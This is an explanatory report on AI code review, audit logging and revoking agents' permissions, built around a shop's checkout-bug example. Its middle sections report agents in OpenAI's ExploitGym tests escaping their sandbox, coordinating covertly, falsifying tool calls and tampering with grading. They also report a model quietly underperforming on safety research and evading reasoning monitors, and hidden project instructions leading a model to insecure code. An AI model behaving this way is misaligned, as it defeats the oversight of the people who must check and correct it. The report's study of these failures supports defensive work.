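Coding agents can review their work in the same conversation in which they wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them more lenient. Ten models judged actions either as a follow-up to their own work or in a new conversation where a user presented the actions for review. In one setting, instructions hidden in a project had led the model to write insecure code. The model was five times more likely to approve that code when reviewing it as a follow-up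 than in a new conversation.

The model also became worse at distinguishing working patches from broken ones. In a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had just written it. A company can easily miss this bias if it tests its reviewer only on code the reviewer didn't write.

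In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit from reviewing in a new session. Song used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, and planted five errors in each. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of planted errors they found with the share of their findings that matched a planted error. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could easily be chance. Song also excluded one run in the original conversation because its records might not have been raw model output.

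The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or an approval, while Song asked for a list of errors. A model may find faults in its own work and still be too lenient when it decides whether they matter. Since a new session costs little, the shop has good reason to use one for approvals, even if it finds few additional errors.

A fresh reviewer still needs to know what the change was for. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) compared a fresh reviewer with one that had also read the design conversation. Both did equally well at finding defects visible in the design, but their results on omissions differed widely. In the bug fix, a reviewer that sees only the new code cannot know that the employee also asked for a refund for the affected customer.

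### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also prefer its own code in a new session, where nothing identifies the author. Earlier studies reported such *self-preference*, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that many of these studies mistook poor judgement for self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, in which case it would often choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

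To separate the two explanations, they took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own answer, then replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model. For judge *J* and question *x*, the difference is

Δs(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, other model's answer, reference)

where *s* is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer to the reference. Only a positive difference counts as self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, about half of the findings lost their statistical significance. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had preferred its own wrong answers 30% of the time on a reading test, but it preferred other models' wrong answers even more. The bias didn't disappear everywhere. Google's Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior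 answers by 22.9 percentage points on a test of general helpfulness.

When models judge code, much of their apparent preference for their own work is a preference for comments. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, a short description of what the code does, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. It did nearly the same when judging two other models' code. After the researchers standardised the code's style, no significant self-preference remained. The problems were short exercises, so longer changes might give different results.

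Hiding the author's name would therefore not help the shop much. A reviewer that favors well-documented code may be too lenient with a clearly explained bad change, whoever wrote it, and language models routinely write clear explanations.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Even a reviewer that doesn't favour the author's work is of little use if it misunderstands the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often agree when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, according to Song's summary, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Related models agreed more, but the vendor's name didn't reliably predict agreement. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither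 company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a more accurate model won't necessarily be a better reviewer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel of reviewers. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ̄ between their errors, their votes are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄)

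independent votes. With unrelated errors, φ̄ is 0 and nine judges give nine votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would have been expected to agree in error less than once. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and people often disagree about those, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to code review.

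Song's experiment is closer to the shop's situation, and its results are more encouraging. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found about as many of the planted errors as a new session of Claude, but partly different ones. Both models found 41.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 52.2% for two sessions of Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by each model found 56.7%, which still left over 40% undetected. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from combining different models. A smaller model from another vendor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing itself.

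Having a different model review the code can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. A reviewer then read each problem and the draft program, without running any code, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
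|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review Codex. But Claude writing alone did slightly better than that pair at about half the cost, so on these problems a company with access to both models had no reason to pay for the review. Codex also improved its drafts considerably by reviewing them itself, so most of the benefit came from having a review, not from using a different reviewer. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, the harm came from letting it rewrite the program. If Codex could only comment, someone could have rejected its 13 bad corrections.

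### Tests that share the author's mistakes

A test checks code against the test author's idea of the right result. A coding agent often writes both the code and its tests, so running the tests may not provide independent evidence that the code is correct. If the agent wrongly treats a second click as a second order, it may also write a test that checks for two charges.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests written before and after the code, using faulty programs that five language models had written and excluding those whose faults were easy to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description before any code caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*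 (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, only about 3% of their tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version, as a useful test should. Many others passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected version, accepting the fault as correct behaviour.

Writing the tests first helps, but not enough to replace review. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the model was given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

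A simple way to check a test is to confirm that it fails on code with a known fault. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal software training who built and ran a healthcare practice's software with coding agents. She had the agents put known faults back into the code and confirmed that the tests then failed. The shop could do the same by running its new test on the old checkout page, where two clicks should still produce two charges and make the test fail.

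### Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of AI developers

AI companies face these problems on a much larger scale, because their agents change the code that trains and tests later models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined this arrangement with methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. They asked how a company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop its agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm, even if no single safeguard failed.

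One study built a model of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and applied three methods to it. The first checks a description of how an organisation should work for missing responsibilities. The second examines how a safety measure could cause or permit harm, for example by coming too late. The third examines where small, ordinary variations in people's work might add up.

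An agent submits its code with an account of what it did and why. A reviewer who reads this account before or alongside the code may confirm the agent's intention instead of checking the result. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. They did not measure the effect, but it is consistent with Kodathala and colleagues' finding that approvers missed most attacks when they relied on an agent's description of its action.

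Each accepted change becomes part of the code that the agent reads before its next task. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what looks normal by the agent's tests and documentation. If the agent regularly overlooks something, the company's tests may eventually miss it too. Reviewing changes in a new session offers little protection, because the reviewer reads the same code.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring of their internal agents that, unlike a permission checker, works only after a session has ended. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. By then, a reviewer may already have merged the change without seeing a warning, though someone can still undo it once the warning arrives.

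The public documents don't identify who keeps access policies up to date, who prepares the catastrophic risk assessments and quarterly summaries that California law requires, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents. They do name someone who can extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce it. The companies may well have assigned all these duties internally.

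These safeguards can also weaken together. As the number of changes grows, staff may allow more exceptions, remove warnings that rarely reveal a problem and spend less time on each review. Each adjustment may be reasonable alone, but all result from the same pressure to work faster. Two reviewers who follow the same relaxed policy are then less independent than one would expect from the company's rules.

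The analysis relies entirely on public documents, so it describes how the work is supposed to happen and can't establish how often these failures occur. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest possible failures, which they then checked themselves. Their method for tracing ordinary variation assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, but within weeks agents at OpenAI were doing so.

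### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. In terms of roles, the agents being tested were trying to gain control over their auditor.

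Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to make the scorer accept a false solution, including replacing the program they were supposed to attack, altering the record of their actions and tampering with the grading process. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully falsified tool calls, all on a small scale. The agents believed the scorer would read these transcripts, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

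According to OpenAI's technical report, the models also attacked the company's own research infrastructure. METR has no independent account of this later break-in because its investigation covered events only through 13 July.

The incident also shows that running two copies of a model separately may not keep them independent. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Separation of duties relies on conspiracies being hard to arrange, and these agents arranged one in a few days. However, they had a common goal, which an author and a reviewer in an ordinary company might not have.

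Human oversight did not stop them in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced an alert on 27 June to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. It did not detect the suspicious activity connected with the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and has clear authority to act.

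METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine in its investigation, and it gave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description. The AI reviewer's report did not make clear that the change was malicious, and a second AI reviewer flagged the report as possibly exaggerating the problem. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer had done this on purpose.

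### AI that builds or checks safeguards

An author can also undermine a safeguard simply by doing poor work on it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

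The stakes are higher at AI companies, where agents help to test other models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents generate test data and test environments, and summarise, filter and analyse the results. It warns that an agent with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage these tests, and the company might then deploy a flawed new model with too few safeguards.

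Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal such behaviour. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade reasoning monitors when instructed to try in tests. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra often recognises when it is being evaluated, and that Apollo Research therefore considered its own tests of the model of limited use. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

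### How much to rely on AI reviewers

The best argument for AI review is that people can't read everything. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic and that around 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, so most of this work would get no review without AI reviewers.

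AI reviewers also find real problems. They found many of the planted errors in Song's experiment and, in the best case, repaired 26 failing programs in Xiang and colleagues' test. METR's June report found that deployed monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. For the woman who ran the healthcare software, AI review was the only practical way to have the code inspected, since she couldn't judge it herself. A separate agent reviewed each change in a new session, and for difficult decisions she consulted models from several vendors without showing them one another's answers.

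Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, want a person to remain part of the review because a deception that can fool one agent might fool two. Friendly Fire, in which the same planted text worked on models from two vendors, gives some support to their objection. An attacker may need only one text to deceive both the author and the reviewer. Accidental mistakes aren't designed to get past anyone, and a second model can catch those it doesn't share.

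Adding a person who reads only the agents' reports would not answer the objection. In the healthcare case, one audit had stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report calculated its pass rate without counting missing checks. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. Another monitor misclassified legitimate work as a failure and repeatedly attempted repairs that disrupted the service. A reviewer with less authority would only have raised a false alarm.

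The operator's control was most reliable over things she could try herself. Changes went to a private test version first, and nothing reached the live system without her approval. The shop's employee can test the checkout page the same way, by pressing the button twice on the test site and checking the payment service for a second charge. This takes no programming knowledge and doesn't depend on either agent's account of the fix. It won't reveal a hidden fault elsewhere in the change, such as a leaked customer record, so someone still has to review the code.

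## Recording actions and withdrawing permission

Suppose the checkout fix goes live, and two weeks later a customer finds a stranger's address in a reply to their ticket. The shop has to find out what posted the address and on whose behalf, which depends on records it kept while the assistant worked. It also has to keep this from happening again. Cancelling a credential may not be enough, because other services may already be carrying out the assistant's requests.

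### What a record must show

A simple log entry contains an account, an action and a time. That is often enough when each account belongs to one person with one job. But an assistant with several roles may read the same order to answer a ticket, to test a fix or to investigate a complaint, and only some of those uses may be within its grant. For the release of the checkout fix, a fuller record might look like this:

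| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person represented | The employee who asked for the fix |
| Agent | The assistant, under its identity for deployment |
| Role | Operator |
| Grant | Version 3, which covers the checkout code but not the payment settings |
| Approval | The employee's confirmation of release 212 for the live server |
| Action | Request to install release 212 |
| Result | The live server reports that release 212 is running |

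A token that names both the employee and the assistant supplies the first two items. If the shop gives each role a separate identity, the assistant's name also shows its role. The other items have to come from elsewhere.

The grant needs a version number because someone may change it later. An investigator who has only the current grant can't tell whether the assistant was within its limits two weeks ago. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the version the user approved, so that later checks enforce the same limits. The result needs its own entry because a request can fail, or succeed without the assistant receiving the answer.

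Nobody assigns the role of attack surface, so none of these items shows whether the assistant was also one at the time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. From that record, the shop could see that the assistant had read a ticket containing hidden instructions shortly before it posted the address.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

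An agent that can edit the log controls the evidence about its own work, so its roles as operator and auditor conflict. This can be a problem even if the agent isn't malicious. An assistant told to free disk space might delete old logs because they are large, and a reviewer would then be unable to tell a deleted entry from an action that never happened.

Agents have also falsified records on purpose, as some did in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests.

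The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. It also recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the system logs. In the shop, the payment service would record each order lookup, and the deployment system would record each release. The assistant could read both logs when acting as an auditor, and its own explanation of what it did would go into a separate file.

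A write-protected log can still be incomplete. The guidance warns that tools may operate outside the boundary that an organisation monitors, so their actions may never reach the log. An accurate entry can also mislead if an attacker is acting through the agent's own account.

### Who wrote the Snowflake flaw?

A dispute in August 2026 showed how easily people can misread an accurate record. On 23 June, Red Agent, an automated security tool made by the company Wiz, had found a flaw in a public code repository owned by the data company Snowflake. The flaw let outsiders run commands in an automated workflow and obtain a credential for Snowflake's internal issue tracker. According to Wiz (2026), Red Agent found and exploited the flaw without human help, five days after it went live. Snowflake, which accepts such research through a disclosure programme, fixed the workflow the same day and replaced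 the credential the next.

Snowflake used its logs to match every unusual query to network addresses that Wiz had used for testing, and concluded that nobody else had got in. The credential belonged to an account named "qa", so the account name alone would not have identified Wiz. Snowflake has not published the logs, so outsiders have to rely on the two companies' statements for this.

The dispute was about who had written the flaw. When Wiz published its findings on 17 August, it blamed Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that proposes fixes for security problems. Its evidence was the commit, or saved set of changes, that had brought the flaw into the main code. That commit listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. The claim lasted about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026). The accounts differ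 as follows:

| Account | Who wrote the faulty lines | What Copilot did |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz at first | Copilot Autofix | Created the flaw |
| The commit history | A Snowflake engineer, in August 2025 | Changed a different file |
| GitHub, after an internal review | A human | Neither wrote nor reviewed the faulty contributions |
| Wiz after its correction | Unclear whether AI helped | Fixed a different file, and checked the change without noticing the flaw |

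The Hacker News found the explanation by reading the individual commits. Snowflake's developers had *squashed* the pull request when they merged it, combining all its commits into one. Copilot's commit had a co-author line, and the combined commit kept it. The faulty lines were in a different commit, dated 25 August 2025, and GitHub's records list a Snowflake engineer as their author.

Wiz corrected its post the same evening. The Register, which had repeated the original claim, changed its headline and apologised to readers. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, acknowledged in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* (2026) that the first version of the post had implied that AI generated the faulty code, and added that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough".

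#### Why the label proves so little

After a squash, a co-author label shows that someone or something contributed to the pull request, but not which lines they wrote. AI-written code can also go unlabelled, because an engineer can paste it in and commit it under their own name. The commit history therefore shows that Copilot Autofix didn't write the faulty lines, but it can't prove that the engineer worked without AI. GitHub can check its own tools' records, but would have trouble ruling out the use of another company's tool.

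The label is no better as evidence of review, since Copilot could have contributed its fix to one file without examining the other. Wiz still maintains that Copilot checked the whole change, and GitHub denies that Copilot Autofix reviewed the faulty part. The companies may partly be talking about different products, although The Next Web considers their positions incompatible. In the body of its post, Wiz attributes the failed check to GitHub Advanced Security, a scanning service that examined the final version, including the faulty file, and reported no problem. Luttwak also refers to that scan. If Wiz means that scan, GitHub's denial about Autofix could also be true. GitHub has the logs that could settle the question.

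Even a scan that covered the faulty lines would not count as approval, because a clean result means only that the scanner found none of the kinds of fault it checks for. Evidence of review would have to identify the reviewer, the exact version reviewed and the verdict.

Both sides had a commercial interest, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. The commit history was public, so a news outlet could check the claim about authorship without relying on either company, but nobody outside GitHub could check the claim about review.

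The shop could have the same problem with its own fix. If it squashes the pull request, the final commit may list the employee, the coding agent and an agent that corrected a spelling mistake as equal co-authors. To find out who introduced a fault, the shop would need the original commits and review records.

### Hidden delegation chains and scattered logs

The Snowflake dispute involved one pull request with a public history. Work that passes between several agents is harder to reconstruct, and the guidance led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre treats this as a separate risk. The guidance is also official US advice because two US agencies helped write it. NSA (2026) announced its release on 30 April, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it the next day.

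The guidance warns that agents may start secondary tasks, create further agents or follow long delegation chains "in ways that are not always visible to operators". For example, the employee might know that the assistant is fixing the checkout page but not that it has asked a second agent for tests, or that the second agent has sent the code to a cloud service. If that service leaked the code, the employee wouldn't know where to start looking for the source of the leak.

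In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, several agents working together on payments or records produce a wrong result. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the decision. Each has a narrow scope and its own log, so an investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events from separate logs and may still be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The organisation then has trouble explaining the outcome, assigning responsibility or showing that it followed the rules.

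According to the guidance, an agent can act differently on an identical prompt because models are partly random and their context and surroundings change. Running the task again may therefore not reproduce what happened, and the original record may be the only evidence of it.

Its recommendations address both problems:

- *For delegation chains*, agents should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Organisations should also keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent that isn't in it.
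- *For scattered logs*, all exchanges between agents should go into one unified audit log, and tool results should appear in the system logs in a form people can read.

The guidance calls for organisations to monitor internal reasoning and memory as well as actions, but warns that such logs become huge, repetitive and loosely structured. It recommends "storage-efficient" methods that lose nothing critical, without explaining how to decide in advance what will be critical. The seven items in the shop's record are a reasonable minimum because they are short and searchable. Full reasoning traces might explain why the assistant posted the address, but the shop needs the short record to find the right trace.

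The guidance is expert advice illustrated with invented cases, so it doesn't show how often organisations lose track of their agents.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

The available surveys provide rough evidence, although security companies paid for them. Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents said AI now handles some decisions and actions without the human approval they would have required a year earlier. In the same survey, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

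If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of the organisations had removed an approval step without being able to audit everything their agents do. The 70% who had removed a step and the 51% who didn't claim full auditing must overlap by at least 21 percentage points. The share could be much larger.

Some organisations in the 70% may have stopped reviewing only trivial actions, so the figure doesn't mean that these organisations let agents do anything without approval. The wording of the questions also had a large effect on the answers about visibility, as 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, while only 49% said they could audit every action. Nobody tested these answers by asking the organisations to trace an actual event, so even the 49% may be too high.

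Lagonsin (2026) adds in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* that the respondents came from 10 markets and that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An AI system with this authority would control permissions as well as do the work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and to log and audit all privilege changes.

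Other vendors' surveys also found gaps. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* covers a survey that the identity company Aembit commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 68% of organizations couldn't accurately distinguish agents' activity from people's. All three sponsors benefit if companies worry about agents. Their surveys used different questions, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but all three found that incomplete records are common.

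### Two agents and one purchase

Records also matter while a task is running, because a valid credential doesn't show how much of a grant other agents have already used. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Narrower tokens don't prevent this. Each agent's permission is already as small as it can be while still allowing a purchase. The limit applies to the task as a whole, so the agents need a shared record of what remains. Before buying, an agent reserves part of the permitted quantity. The system accepts the reservation only if

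used + reserved + requested ≤ limit

With a limit of one, agent A's request gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the system accepts it. Agent B's request then gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the system refuses it. Checking and reserving must happen as one indivisible step, because otherwise both agents could check before either reserved anything, and both would find one item available.

#### When nobody knows whether the purchase went through

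Suppose agent A sends its order and receives no answer before the time limit. The seller may never have received the order, or may have completed it but the confirmation was lost. If the agent sends the order again, it may buy a second item.

The usual protection is a *stable request identifier*, a label that stays the same each time the program resends a request. A seller that supports duplicate detection records the label and does not carry out the order twice. If both clicks on the shop's own checkout page sent the same order identifier, the payment service could recognise the second as a duplicate and charge the customer only once.

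This protection is less reliable for agents than for ordinary software. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, a conventional program repeats the same request, whereas an agent may make a new plan. It might change the details, split the order in two or switch tools, and the new request has a different identifier. If the agent goes to a different seller, that seller has no record of the first order. The shared reservation still helps because the one permitted item remains reserved whatever the agent tries next.

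For this to work, the system must not release the reservation just because time has run out. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the version of the grant that authorized it. The item counts as possibly bought until the seller answers a query or some other record confirms what happened. This can delay a legitimate purchase. A seller may also be able to block duplicates without reporting whether the original order succeeded, which makes a retry safe but leaves the outcome unknown.

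### What revocation cannot undo

If the user revokes the grant during the timeout, agent A can't try again, but the original order may still arrive. Revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted.

| State of the work | What revocation does | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the data | Blocks the read | Nothing, if the service checks every request |
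| The agent has a copy | Blocks further reads | Controls on how the agent uses and shares the copy |
| A service has received a request | Blocks a retry | The service's help in cancelling it or reporting its outcome |
| A recipient has the information | Blocks further messages | No access control can recall what was sent |

Later actions can sometimes make up for the effects of earlier ones. The user can return the second item, and the shop can refund a double charge. But the shop can't make a customer forget a stranger's address. Zhou and Zhang list recovery across several services as an open problem, because some services can cancel requests, prevent duplicates or report outcomes and others can't.

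Even the first row of the table depends on the service checking permissions again. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's invented cases, a support agent stores the permission decisions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component, and the agent keeps using those decisions to call account-management functions. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Complete mediation is meant to prevent this by requiring a new check for each request.

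VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, represents delegations of permission as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of valid delegations leads to it. If two of the shop's employees use the same log-searching agent, one can withdraw their delegation without interrupting the other's work. But removing one employee's delegation won't stop an agent that has started to misbehave, so someone must have the authority to remove every delegation. In an interview with Zorz, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says the head of security is responsible for how quickly an agent can be stopped, and the business leader who approved its use is responsible for the outcome.

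### Authority that depends on current evidence

People usually revoke a permission when they notice a reason to, but the reason for granting it can disappear without anyone noticing. The shop may have let its assistant deploy to the test site unattended because it did well in trials. If the vendor later replaces the model, the account, token and grant stay the same, even though the trials tested the old model.

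Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to connect an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. The central distinction is between evidence that is *valid* and evidence that is *applicable*. A trial report can be genuine and unexpired, and therefore valid, but not apply to the new model. If *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts at time *t* is

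E* = {e : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)}

Shajari's system then works as follows:

1. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "the assistant deploys only the version it was given".
2. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims to determine the agent's current authority. This can never exceed a ceiling that the responsible principal has set.
3. If the authority has changed, the system raises a version number, the *authority epoch*, by one.
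4. Before an action takes effect, a checkpoint compares the epoch under which the system authorized it with the current one, and rejects the action if they differ.

Changes to an agent's model, prompt, tools, memory or learned skills can trigger a new evaluation, as can changes outside the agent. In Shajari's example, there is evidence that a trading agent performs safely in normal markets. That evidence no longer applies during a severe disruption, so the system may lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations. The agent can later regain its authority based on new evidence.

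Checking the epoch prevents queued actions from going ahead under an outdated authorization. Suppose the system authorizes an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A program that checks the epoch rejects the order, which can then go ahead only after a complete new authorization. Without that check, the program would treat everything in the queue as approved and send the order.

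The system keeps a graph of which evidence and claims depend on which conditions, so after a small update it re-evaluates only what the change might affect. If the shop's assistant gets a new tool for reading tickets, the evidence about deployments might still apply, but the evidence about resisting hidden instructions might not. The epoch stays the same if the re-evaluation doesn't change the agent's authority.

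Shajari's system can reduce authority by degrees, whereas the veto in *Trust Is Not a Score* blocks the whole task. The assistant might lose the right to deploy but still be able to draft fixes. This approach suits agents that rewrite their own prompts or memory as they work, because their behaviour can change while their identity and credentials stay the same.

Shajari has tested the proposal only on trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority as its rules required, and a local gateway rejected outdated actions before they reached the broker. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm in a real company. Shajari doesn't claim that it does, and warns that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it.

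The graph is probably the weakest part in practice, because the system can re-evaluate only the dependencies that someone has declared. If the shop doesn't list the model version as a condition of its trials, or the vendor changes the model without announcing it, the old evidence will still count. The protection against outdated actions also depends on the service that carries them out, because authority can change during any gap between checking the epoch and producing the effect.

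New evidence also costs money and may be unreliable. A company that repeats its trials after every model update may be tempted to shorten them, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. Even so, the shop could apply the basic idea without Shajari's software by recording the model version and tools used in each trial. If either changed, a person would have to approve deployments until the assistant had passed the trials again.
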